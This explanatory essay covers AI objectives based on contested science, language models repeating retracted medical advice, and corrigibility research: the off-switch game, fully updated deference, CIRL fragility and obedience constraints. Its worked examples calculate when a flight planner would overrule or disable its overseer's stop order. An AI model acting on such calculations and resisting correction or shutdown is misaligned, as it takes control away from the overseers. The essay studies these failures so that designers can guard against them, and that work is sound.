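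Averages like these hide big differences between fields. A *living guideline* handles this with a standing panel that revises individual recommendations as new studies arrive, without waiting to rewrite the whole document. The WHO's living guideline on COVID-19 drugs, for example, recommended the antibody sotrovimab for some patients in January 2022. By September the virus had mutated, laboratory tests suggested the drug no longer worked well, and the panel strongly recommended against it. Software that copied the January advice and waited three years to update would have kept suggesting a drug that probably did nothing.

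Revising a target quickly also causes problems. The WHO panel advised against the drug remdesivir in November 2020 and in favour of it for some patients in April 2022, as trial results accumulated. A hospital that rebuilds its software each time the advice changes spends money and may make mistakes, and staff can lose confidence in advice that keeps changing. Panels are expensive too. Australia's living COVID-19 guidelines, which at first changed weekly, stopped updating in mid-2023 when the funding ended. A system set to follow "the current Australian guideline" would have kept using a document that nobody maintained, without showing an error message. It would help if the system raised an alarm when its source had not been updated for too long.

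### Language models and superseded advice

This problem affects language models in many subjects, because people ask them about drugs, diets and climate, and their training text contains decades of old advice.

Anthropic and OpenAI ask their models to rely on evidence, not simply to repeat official positions. The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and says that seeking the truth can require disagreeing with experts. An internal version that became public in late 2025 said explicitly that Claude's uncertainty should follow evidence and sound reasoning even where this is in tension with official scientific or government bodies. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec ask its models to use evidence and reliable sources, and to express uncertainty when it would matter to the user. They rank a confident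 right answer above a hedged right one, and a confident wrong answer last, below giving no answer.

Calibration is a better target than agreement with an authority, because it still makes sense when authorities conflict or change their minds. But it is much harder to check. Anyone can compare an answer with the WHO's website, while measuring calibration takes many questions with known answers, which contested questions lack. A model may also be wrong about how good its own reasoning is. It is probably safest for a model to report the official position, with its date, and say separately how strong the evidence looks.

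Tests from 2025 suggest that models often failed at the simpler task of noticing that a source had been retracted or seriously questioned. Mike Thelwall and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 217 such papers and asked it to assess the quality of each one 30 times. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or a serious problem, and most of the papers got high marks. When asked directly about 61 claims from such papers, the model endorsed them about two-thirds of the time. In a smaller test at the University of Tennessee, GPT-4o answered questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. It cited the retracted work in five cases and advised caution in three.

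Juraj Vladika and colleagues collected 512 questions whose verdicts had changed, drawing on systematic reviews of medical research. All eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge. One likely reason is that an old conclusion has had years to spread through textbooks, websites and later papers, while its replacement may appear in only a few places. A model that learns from the volume of text will tend to repeat the older view, and ranking conclusions by citation count would have a similar bias.

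These models are now old, and newer ones that search the web can do better. But searching alone doesn't fix the problem, because retracted papers often remain online in copies without a retraction notice. Developers can have a model check each paper it cites against the Retraction Watch database, which has been free to use since 2023, and prefer the latest version of a guideline to the most quoted one. They can also test models on questions where the consensus has changed, because a model that answers 95% of medical questions correctly might still get most of those wrong with little effect on its overall score.

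## Systems that treat their own objective as uncertain

A designer who doubts an objective can build that doubt into the system. The system then treats the written objective, along with people's orders and behaviour, as evidence of what they really want, rather than maximizing it as written. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed much of this approach, partly to give AI systems an incentive to accept correction. It works best when people know what they want and the system doesn't. When the science is contested, people often don't know the answer either, so the system loses much of its incentive to accept correction.

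### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI system share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a version in which the system gives each possible reward a probability, updates these probabilities by watching the person, and uses them to choose its actions. The person benefits when the system learns the reward, so teaching the system can be worthwhile.

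In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the system makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she ignored the system, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The system would infer that she prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she made one of each instead, she would lose 0.02, but the system would infer that she values both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

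*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a much larger problem, building houses in Minecraft, where more than 10⁴⁰⁰ designs are possible. Only the person could see the blueprint, so the assistant predicted the design and the person's next moves, then planned its own. With a simulated person, it built about 26% of each house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert.

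This is good evidence that a system can work with a huge number of possible goals. But every participant knew which house to build, and the theory depends on that knowledge. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the calculations exponentially faster by exploiting the fact that "the human is a full information agent". *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the human knows the objective.

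### Inverse reward design

A system can also learn from the objective its designer wrote down. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer picks an objective because it produces good behaviour in the situations she has in mind. The probability that some other objective, w, is the one she really meant is then proportional to

prior(w) × e^(β × V(w)) ÷ Z(w)

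V(w) measures how well the behaviour produced by the written objective would score under w in those situations. β is how skilled the designer is assumed to be, and Z(w) corrects for objectives that would score almost any behaviour highly. If two objectives lead to the same behaviour in the designer's situations, they are equally likely unless the prior favours one, even if she wrote down only one of them.

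"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on a simulated robot whose designer had planned for dirt and grass but forgotten about lava. The training maps had no lava, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that took the written objective literally ran into lava much more often than robots that used that method. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into categories that didn't include lava.

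To keep the robot out of the lava, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it maximize the worst-case reward over the range of objectives it had inferred. Maximizing the expected reward wouldn't have been enough, because that is the same as maximizing the average of the objectives, so the robot would have ignored its uncertainty. The worst-case approach has the usual drawback of maximin, since the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good.

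The method could be useful for a flight planner that its designers had tested only at night, when contrails can only warm. A contrail penalty would produce the same night routes whether or not it included daytime cooling, so the planner would treat the daytime penalty as unknown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key. The robot's designer can answer at once that she doesn't want it in lava, but the planner's designers can't say how strongly daytime contrails cool.

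### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same framework to analyze when a system would let someone switch it off. In the game, the system can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let an overseer decide.

This version of the invented example includes the full reroute but not the partial one. The full reroute's saving, u, is +100 tonnes under model 1 and −40 tonnes under model 2, and the two models are equally likely.

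- Acting without asking is worth E[u] = (100 − 40) ÷ 2 = 30 tonnes.
- Stopping is worth 0.
- Deferring to an overseer who knows u is worth E[max(u, 0)] = (100 + 0) ÷ 2 = 50 tonnes, because she allows the detour only when it helps.

Deferring gains 20 tonnes, the value of perfect information in this example, because getting that information from the overseer doesn't reduce the gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational overseer who knows u is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if u could be either positive or negative, so the system doesn't need a separate rule requiring it to obey.

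The gain shrinks as the system becomes more confident in model 1, to 4 tonnes at a weight of 90% and to zero at 100%.

Designers could strengthen the system's incentive to defer by making it less certain about its objective than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the system less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

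#### An overseer who makes mistakes

They also considered overseers who make mistakes, allowing an action with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−u/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 20 tonnes, the overseer would wrongly stop the helpful detour 0.7% of the time and wrongly allow the harmful one 12% of the time. Deferring would still be worth about 47 tonnes. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes and found that the system's choice depends on only five statistics.

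The formula makes large mistakes rare, which suits someone who knows what is at stake and occasionally slips, but not a scientific dispute. An overseer who trusts the wrong contrail model can be just as wrong about a saving of 100 tonnes as about a saving of one.

Suppose instead that the overseer identifies the right model with probability q, whatever the stakes. She allows the detour if she thinks model 1 is right and stops it otherwise. Obeying her is then worth

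½ × 100 × q − ½ × 40 × (1 − q) = 70q − 20

This is more than the 30 tonnes from acting alone only if q is above 50/70, or about 0.71.

| Chance that the overseer is right | Value of obeying her | Value of acting anyway after she says stop |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | −40 |
| 80% | 36 | −12 |
| 71% | 30 | 0 |
| 60% | 22 | 16 |
| 50% | 15 | 30 |

The last column comes from updating the planner's weights based on her verdict. After a stop order, model 1 has a weight of 1 − q, so the detour is worth 100 − 140q tonnes. If she is right 60% of the time, the detour is still worth 16 tonnes, so a planner that maximizes expected savings will fly it whether she approves it or orders a stop.

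The threshold also rises with the planner's confidence. At a weight of 90% on model 1, obeying is worth 94q − 4 tonnes and acting alone is worth 86 tonnes, so obeying is better only if the overseer is correct more than about 96% of the time. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds a similar trade-off between the system's uncertainty and the overseer's rationality in games with adversaries.

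The value of the overseer's verdict depends on how much it adds to what the planner already knows. If both rely on CoCiP and the same papers, her verdict may be no more useful to the planner than a coin toss, even if she is a distinguished climate scientist.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, proved a general version of this. A system that observes everything its overseer observes never needs to defer, even if neither of them knows the full truth. When each has some private information, the best arrangement may be partial deference. In their example, a user knows which version of an operating system she has, and an assistant knows whether some file-deleting code is old or new. The payoffs are:

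| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the overseer more information, or giving the system less, made the system defer less.

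A design that relies on this incentive needs an overseer who adds information and a system that correctly estimates how reliable she is. Both conditions may be realistic when the question is what she wants. When it is a question such as whether a contrail warms or cools, the designers should assume that the system will sometimes calculate that overruling her is better.

### Fully updated deference

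A system that expects to learn from people may prefer to collect their information and then act without them. *Fully updated deference* sets out this objection, which came from the research institute MIRI. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a system that is uncertain whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples.

1. The system starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers reach for the off switch. This is strong evidence that they don't want blue paperclips.
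2. The system doesn't know which of the other two they want, but they do. If its only alternative is to guess, it does better by letting them switch it off and take over.
3. It has another option, though. It can avoid being switched off, find out what they want, and then make that.
4. It can foresee this from the beginning, so it may resist before it has learned anything.

In the contrail example, obeying an overseer who is right 80% of the time is worth 36 tonnes. If the planner could disable her override, gather data that identify the right model 95% of the time, and then decide alone, it would get 70 × 0.95 − 20 = 46.5 tonnes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that a system with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn, and then decide.

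A planner that really is right 95% of the time would do less climate damage by overruling her. But a system can finish learning and still be wrong. Uncertainty that can't be resolved doesn't help either. If no available evidence could distinguish models 1 and 2, the planner would average over them, value the detour at 30 tonnes and fly it, just as it would if it were certain of its objective.

Russell replied that a rule for learning human values is much easier to write than the values themselves, just as a square-root algorithm is easier to write than the root of a trillion-digit number. He also maintained that the original paper's reasons why the system would let people switch it off still held, because its beliefs start out weak and converge gradually. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that learning values was progress, but not towards a working off switch, because if the rule leads to the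 wrong target, the system pursues that target anyway.

Yudkowsky's objection seems the stronger one for contested science. A planner's learning rule has to include some model of contrails, and if that model is wrong, data from more flights can make the planner more confident without making it more accurate.

In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave give a simpler version of the problem by extending the off-switch game to 100 rounds. (*Corrigible* systems let people correct them or switch them off, and CIRL is short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) A system that proposes a bad action and gets an order to switch off learns that this action is bad, but it could use the other 99 rounds to try something else, so it stays on. Letting the overseer answer "wait" fixes this if she knows the value of the other actions, because she would then say "off" only when nothing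 else is worth trying.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes three conditions that the off-switch result requires. The system's uncertainty must be well calibrated, the overseer's interventions must be good enough evidence about the objective, and the system must have no other source for the same information.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a system without calibrated uncertainty can do harm on average whatever orders the human gives. In its example, there is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a sign error in the reward function. The error is disastrous half the time, so in 5% of runs the faulty system takes an action that it values at +54 but whose true value is -50. Those runs lower the average by 2.5 points, and no run can gain more than 2, so the average is negative.

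Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system is uncertain about one number in its reward function but not about the sign in front of it. An order to stop can change its estimate of the number, but carrying on still gives a higher reward under both possible values.

A contrail planner could fail in the same way without a programming error. Suppose it has scored thousands of flights with CoCiP and now gives model 1 a weight of 99%. An overseer who is right 90% of the time tells it to stop. The odds on model 1 fall from 99:1 to 11:1, a weight of about 92%, and the detour still seems to save 88 tonnes. If CoCiP made the same error on every flight, the 99% was never justified. And if the true model isn't on the planner's list, no amount of evidence will give it any weight.

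#### Should robots be obedient?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares systems that always follow orders with systems that use orders to infer what a person wants and then act on that. If the person sometimes gives poor orders and the system's model is right, the best inferring system does better than the obedient one. The more mistakes the person makes, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, though the system takes longer to learn what the person wants.

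The results changed when the researchers gave the system the wrong list of *features*, the things the person might care about. Irrelevant extra features made the system obey more often than it should have, but it still did well. When features were missing, it obeyed too little and could do worse than a system that always obeyed. For example, a land-planning system that scores only birds and carbon cannot account for an ecologist's order to save a meadow with rare soil fungi, so it may treat the order as a mistake.

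Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also propose a test in which the system obeys its first ten orders regardless and records the share it would have followed if each order had been its only evidence. If that share is low, the model is probably missing something, and the system keeps obeying. In simulations, systems with this test did better than systems without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

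Carey points out that software will pass the test if it treats two different actions as one and always carries out the worse version, because it will record perfect agreement with the human. Contested science creates another gap in the test, because the ecologist may not know about the fungi either. She would then never give the order that could reveal the missing feature.

### Obedience as a constraint

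Designers can avoid relying on the incentive by making the system obey stop orders whatever it calculates. When Carey did this in his example, the human could get an average of 0.9 points instead of a loss. The protection failed again once the faulty system could avoid the state in which the switch worked. Carey recommends a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system, together with a reward that gives the system no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it.

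Two papers from 2025 develop this further. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks deference strictly above the task, so no gain on the task can make up for disobeying. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to modify any goal so that a system pursuing it accepts changes. Unlike the off-switch game, this method doesn't require the system to be pursuing human interests.

A bolder proposal makes corrigibility the system's only goal. As Robert Wiblin summarizes it, a system that also has a task such as curing cancer will have drives that work against accepting correction, so the proposal leaves out any such task.

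The overseer can still be wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also shows that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, so a system can obey every order and still do harm. A dosing program that obeyed hospital staff in 2007 would have kept patients' blood glucose in the requested range of 80–110 mg/dL.

Obeying an overseer can be worthwhile even if she is a mediocre judge of the science. If she is right 60% of the time, obeying her saves 22 tonnes per flight, 8 fewer than acting alone. But obedience saves more on average if there is a 10% chance that the planner has a hidden fault that makes each detour add 100 tonnes, and she would notice and stop those detours.

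- Acting alone is worth 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 100 = 17 tonnes.
- Obeying is worth 0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × 0 = 19.8 tonnes.

Obedience is better whenever the chance that the planner has a hidden fault is above about 7%. The designers have to make this calculation and impose the result, because a planner with a hidden fault doesn't take the fault into account.

The case for obeying a stop order is strongest when stopping is safe. When a flight planner stops rerouting aircraft, they fly their ordinary routes. But if an insulin program stops mid-treatment, a nurse has to take over, so its designers have to decide what happens after a stop as well as who can order one.

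A system that needs approval for every action can be safe but practically useless. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks before picking up each mug. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. In their examples, systems that broke the strict definition mostly paused, waited for information or fell back on cautious behaviour, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had rejected. For contrails, a planner could make routine detours without asking, obey every stop order, and ask first when its models give conflicting results on whether a contrail warms or cools.

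### Uncertainty about wants and uncertainty about facts

The expected value of an action combines two kinds of unknowns:

value(action) = Σ P(outcome, given the action) × worth(outcome)

An outcome's worth depends on what people want, while its probability depends on how the world works. In most assistance games, the system is uncertain about worth. The overseer can resolve this uncertainty because she is the authority on what she wants, or at least knows it much better than the system does.

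A planner that doesn't know whether to give more weight to warming in 2039 or in 2119 can ask the responsible ministry, and the answer settles what the planner should do. But if the planner asks whether contrail efficacy is 0.37 or 0.21, the ministry can only repeat what scientists have told it. If the ministry would give the same answer whichever figure is right, that answer gives the planner no reason to change how likely it considers each figure. Resolving a factual question takes a new measurement or someone with independent evidence.

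*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes this separation a mathematical assumption. Given what the designer truly wants, the objective she writes down is independent of how the environment works, so a system that already knew what she wanted could learn nothing more about the environment from her objective. Objectives based on contested science usually mix the designer's values with claims about the world. The American Airlines planner's contrail charge combined a price of $50 a tonne, which is largely a value choice, with a table of warming averages from CoCiP, so someone who edits the charge could be correcting either the price or the averages.

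A system that treats all its uncertainty as uncertainty about what people want can draw the wrong lesson from their behaviour. In 2007, a system that watched intensive care staff give insulin could have concluded either that they wanted patients to survive and believed tight blood sugar control would help, or that they wanted low blood sugar for its own sake. Both explanations predict the same doses until the evidence changes, as it did with the NICE-SUGAR trial. A system that had settled on the second explanation would have kept lowering blood sugar after the reason for doing so had gone.

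Milli and colleagues point to work by Owain Evans and others that models people as possibly holding false beliefs. That work is a step towards telling the two explanations apart. Asking directly about outcomes is simpler. Staff in 2007 could easily have said whether they would still want a range of 80–110 mg/dL if it didn't save lives.

Designers can build the distinction between values and probabilities into the overseer's controls by asking for a reason after the system has obeyed each stop order. "We don't want flights diverted over this town" should change how much the system values an outcome, while "That humidity sensor has been faulty all week" should change a probability. "I don't trust this model" is weaker evidence unless the overseer can say what she has seen that the system hasn't, but designers can use it to decide what to measure next.

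Asking people what they value won't settle some disputes either. Two ecologists can disagree about whether an orchid is worth three common weeds even though each knows what they want. The system can learn both answers perfectly, but somebody still has to decide whose answer counts.

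## Changing the target of a system in operation

When designers learn that a running system's target is wrong, they may only have to change one number. If scientists have abandoned the concept behind the target, the designers also have to work out what they wanted the target to achieve. Governments have decades of experience with changing numbers, because the IPCC keeps revising the factors that convert emissions of other greenhouse gases into CO2 equivalents.

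### Methane's conversion factor

The *global warming potential* of a gas is the total forcing from one tonne of it over a set period, usually 100 years, divided by the total forcing from one tonne of CO2 over the same period. Offset Guide (2019) lists methane's value in four successive IPCC reports. *Emission metrics in WG I Physical Science Basis* (Collins and Frame, 2021) gives the value from the sixth report, and a United Nations negotiating document gives the 1992 value.

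| IPCC report | Methane, 100 years | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 supplement | 11 | Counts direct warming only |
| Second (1995) | 21 | Adds indirect effects, such as extra ozone |
| Third (2001) | 23 | Lower estimate of CO2's own forcing |
| Fourth (2007) | 25 | Larger effect on water vapour in the stratosphere |
| Fifth (2013) | 28 | Longer lifetime for methane, among other things |
| Sixth (2021) | 27.9 | Several corrections that nearly cancel |

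Methane's factor can change even when scientists have learned nothing new about methane. The IPCC's *Working Group I* report explained in 2001 that a lower forcing for CO2 raises the values of all the other gases, because their forcing is divided by that of CO2. That report also added 25% to methane's effect for ozone and 5% for water vapour. IPCC (2007) raised the 5% to 15%, which takes the factor from 23 to about 25 (23 × 1.40 ÷ 1.30 = 24.8).

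The IPCC used different methods to calculate methane's 100-year global warming potential in its fifth and sixth reports, though the values are nearly identical. Warming from methane makes land and oceans absorb less CO2. The fifth report's value of 28 leaves this effect out, and including it gives 34. The sixth report's 27.9 includes it, and would be 26.4 without it.

Suppose a company can afford to cut either 1 tonne of methane or 26.5 tonnes of CO2. At a factor of 25, the methane counts as 25 tonnes of CO2, so the company cuts the CO2. At 28, it cuts the methane. It would still cut the methane at 27.9, but at 26.4 it would go back to cutting the CO2.

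A wrong choice makes little difference here. If 28 is right, cutting the CO2 gives up 1.5 tonnes, or about 5% of the possible benefit. Collins and Frame give an uncertainty of ±11, or a range of roughly 17 to 39, and note that all the revisions have stayed within it. The time horizon matters much more, since the fifth report's value over 20 years is 84.

#### Why reporting rules freeze a version

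Countries report their emissions under the United Nations climate convention, the UNFCCC. Its rules specify one version of the factors used to convert greenhouse gases to carbon dioxide equivalents, which stays in force until governments agree on another. According to UNFCCC's *Common metrics*, developed countries used the 1995 values until 2015, when they switched to those in the IPCC's fourth report, published eight years earlier. In 2022, when the sixth report was already out, governments agreed that every country would use the fifth report's values by the end of 2024.

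Freezing the factor that converts methane to CO2-equivalent keeps reports comparable. A country that emits a steady 10 million tonnes of methane a year reports 210 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent at a factor of 21 and 280 million at 28. If it switched from 21 to 28, its emissions would seem to rise by a third. *Global Warming Potentials (GWP)*, a table based on the American inventory of April 2005, keeps methane at 21 for this reason, four years after the IPCC moved to 23.

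When a value is frozen, people keep making choices with a number that scientists have replaced. Under a scheme that still counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of CO2 in 2014, cutting 22 tonnes of CO2 would have ranked above cutting 1 tonne of methane, even though the latest IPCC report valued that methane at 28 tonnes. Freezing can also make results harder to compare if groups switch at different times. From 2015, developed countries counted a tonne of methane as 25 tonnes of CO2 in their reports, while the rule for developing countries still specified 21.

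Governments can reduce both problems by reporting the tonnes of each gas as well as the total, because anyone can then recalculate the whole series with a new factor. The UNFCCC's 2022 decision, *Common metrics used to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence*, also lets countries report other metrics alongside the official one if they state the values and the IPCC report they came from.

Some newer metrics change the formula as well as the conversion factor. The standard method treats a new source of 1 tonne of methane a year as 27 tonnes of CO2 a year. Collins and Frame describe an alternative, GWP*, that treats it as 108 tonnes a year for 20 years and 6.75 tonnes a year after that. Both methods add up to 2,700 tonnes over a century, but they can give different dates for when a country reaches net zero. A country can't convert its past totals by multiplying them by a fixed correction, because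 GWP* depends on how its methane emissions have changed over time.

### When a better theory drops the concept

A target can also refer to something that a better theory doesn't contain. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an *ontology* is the set of things and states in a system's model of the world. The paper's example is a system whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If its designers replace the model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not basic objects, the old definition no longer refers to anything in the model.

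De Blanc's remedy is to translate the goal from the old model to the new one:

1. Describe each model as a finite list of states, with the probability that each action leads from one state to another and the probability of what the system would observe there.
2. Look for two mappings. One turns each new state into probabilities over old states, and the other goes back.
3. Choose the pair of mappings that makes each model best at imitating the other. To test a pair, start in a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back and compare it with the new model's own prediction. Do the same in the other direction, and for observations. The error measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.
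4. Value each new state by averaging the old values:

new value(state) = Σ P(old state, given the new state) × old value(old state)

He tried this on a system whose model of the world is a corridor with four positions and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The system then updates its model to five positions. Ten searches from random starting points matched the ends of the two corridors almost perfectly and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones, so the translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

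If the system's goal had been the less convenient one of standing in the second position from the left, the same mapping would assign 1 to the new second position and 0.503 to the new middle position. The value of about half comes from the geometry of the corridor, not from anyone's decision that the middle was half as good.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for finite models and takes too much computation for large ones. His search also found several solutions, and he reported the best.

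#### One giraffe becomes four

In August 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, recognized four species of giraffe instead of one. *Effective conservation and management of giraffe require adopting recent advances* says the old classification relied mainly on coat patterns and geography studied about 60 years ago. Newer genetic evidence did not fit that classification. The IUCN had last assessed giraffes in 2016, when it listed the single species as vulnerable, according to Mongabay's *Giraffe is now officially four species*. Zimmer (2025) reported preliminary data suggesting that three of the four new species are threatened with extinction.

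Suppose a land planner has to protect 30% of every species' range. Giraffes occupy 100 squares of its map, and it has protected 30 of them. Suppose giraffes are then split into four species with ranges of 10, 15, 25 and 50 squares, and all the protected land is in the largest range. De Blanc's method would probably map each new species to "giraffe", so the translated goal would be to protect 30 squares of giraffe range, which the plan already does. If the planner instead applies the 30% rule to each species, it needs to protect 3, 4.5, 7.5 and 15 squares. The total is still 30, but the current plan protects no land for three of the species.

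Translating the old goal fails here because a translation can preserve only the distinctions that goal contained. Scientists split the giraffe into more than one species because the old concept lacked a distinction, and a faithful translation would lack it too.

Applying the old rule to the new list of species isn't neutral either. With CAPTAIN's weights for extinction risk, having 30% of a vulnerable species on restored land scores 16 × 0.3 = 4.8. If three of the new giraffe species were vulnerable and the fourth were of least concern, having 30% of each would score (3 × 16 + 1) × 0.3 = 14.7. Giraffes would count for about three times as much, even though there were no more of them. Conversely, if taxonomists merged a rare beetle with a common one, the rare population might lose its extra weight while still dying out.

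LessWrong's *Ontology identification* describes a system told to produce diamond, defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. When the system learns about atomic nuclei, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than carbon-12, counts as carbon. Knowing the physics doesn't settle whether the people who wanted diamonds would care about the difference. Redefining a category can therefore involve a value judgement that nobody notices, so someone accountable should make that judgement openly.

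The page also describes a system that can't represent the new theory at all, so it has to explain the new evidence in old terms, however strained the explanation becomes. A planner whose database has one entry for giraffes would similarly have to treat genetic differences between populations as variation within one species.

#### Which concepts survive a change of theory

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that these are many different problems, some much harder than others. One group involves a change of *granularity*, meaning how finely a model divides things up. A species split belongs to this group and is probably one of the easier problems, since both classifications cover the same animals.

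Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one model's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. They assume that both models make the same predictions about some set of observations, and that each model's concepts fully explain how those observations are related. The concept must then meet two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once its value is known, the separate observations tell nothing more about each other.
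- *Redundancy*: any one of the observations is enough to work out its value.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. It can be determined from any large portion of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one portion don't help predict the details of another.

"Giraffe" probably fails the first condition. Even if you know an animal is a giraffe, one stretch of its DNA still helps to predict another, because both reflect which of the four lineages it belongs to. A single score for biodiversity probably fails the second, since you can't tell from a list of a valley's birds how many amphibians live there. Wentworth and Lorell note that sometimes no concept meets both conditions. A designer can still use the conditions as a rough guide to which targets are likely to need redefining.

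### Planning for the change in advance

Flood planners have a well-developed method for changing course, called *adaptive policy pathways*. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands set out a version in 2013. Planners list the possible actions, estimate the conditions under which each would stop being good enough, and map which actions could follow. They watch for signs that those conditions are approaching. London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, works in much the same way, tracking ten indicators and getting a full review every ten years. After the plan's first full review, the Environment Agency moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

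These plans usually keep the goal and change the actions. A designer can use the same approach for the goal itself.

Changing a target starts with a record of the evidence behind it. For a blood-sugar program in 2006, the record could have been one sentence: "80–110 mg/dL, because a trial in one surgical unit found fewer deaths." Anyone who read that in 2009 would have known that the NICE-SUGAR trial was relevant to the target. The record should also state which parts of the target are value choices, such as the flight planner's $50 a tonne, because new evidence alone can't overturn those.

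The target then needs an owner with the authority to change it. Nearly 200 governments decide on the UNFCCC's factors together, which helps explain the slow pace. Their scientific advisory body took up the subject in 2009, postponed parts of it in 2016 and again in 2017, and has scheduled its next discussion for 2027. A software team can move faster by giving one person and a deputy the authority to change the target.

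An expiry date has more force than a review date. The 2022 decision requires governments to consider by 2028 whether the factors need updating, but the factors stay in force until governments adopt "a further decision", so missing the review would leave them unchanged. An earlier UNFCCC draft, also from 2022, included optional wording that tied the next change to a later IPCC report, but the final text left it out. The American Clean Air Act requires a review of the main air-quality standards every five years, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has often been late. With an expiry date, the system switches to a safe fallback if nobody renews the target. An insulin program, for example, could fall back to a wider blood-sugar range.

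#### Triggers

Some findings should prompt a review before the expiry date, and the owner should list them before anyone knows the results. For a contrail planner, the list might include:

- two independent climate models that put contrail efficacy below 0.2 or above 0.6;
- satellite measurements showing less than half the predicted reduction in contrails, two months in a row;
- a correction or retraction of a study in the evidence record;
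- a new version of CoCiP that changes more than 5% of routes.

Requiring two bad months in a row prevents many false alarms. If chance alone produces a bad month 5% of the time, a trigger that needs only one has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in two years. Requiring two in a row lowers that chance to about 5%. Waiting for the second month is acceptable for contrails but might not be for a drug dose.

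A trigger should start a review, not change the target automatically. Otherwise anyone who can produce the finding controls the system.

#### Running two targets side by side

Before switching targets, the owner can apply both to the same cases while the system acts on only one. American health statisticians did something similar when they adopted a new classification of causes of death in 1999. They coded a large set of 1996 death certificates under both the old and new rules. The new rules assigned about 30% fewer deaths to influenza and pneumonia and about 55% more to Alzheimer's disease. Researchers could use these differences to separate a real change in deaths from a disease from a change in the coding.

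For a planner, the useful way to compare the old and new targets is to count the actions that differ. If a new efficacy value halves every score but changes only 2% of routes, the owner mainly has to correct the reports. A trial run also reveals software faults, but it can't show which target is better if both are scored with the same contrail model.

#### Correcting past decisions

The owner also has to decide whether to reopen decisions made under the old target. The American transplant network reopened them when it credited patients with waiting time they had lost because of the race multiplier. The case for correction is strongest when identifiable people lost something that the owner can still restore. An airline can't undo last year's detours, but it can restate the savings it reported if it kept the inputs and a record of which version of the target it used.

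### The risk of revising too readily

One danger of frequent revision is that the target swings after each new finding. Collins and Frame break the change in methane's factor between the fifth and sixth reports into steps. Updated gas concentrations raise it from 28.5 to 29.5, and new forcing calculations raise it to 35.2. Corrections for atmospheric adjustments, chemistry and methane's lifetime then lower it to 30.4, 27.7 and 26.4, and the carbon-cycle response raises it to 27.9. If these six changes had arrived a year apart in that order, a system that adopted each one would have moved its target six times and ended up almost where it started. The company choosing between methane and 26.5 tonnes of CO2 would have switched when the factor fell to 26.4 and switched back when it rose to 27.9.

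Early findings are more likely to be exaggerated than later ones, because small studies produce more striking results by chance and striking results attract attention. This is a reason for caution both when changing a target and when first adopting one, as with tight blood-sugar control.

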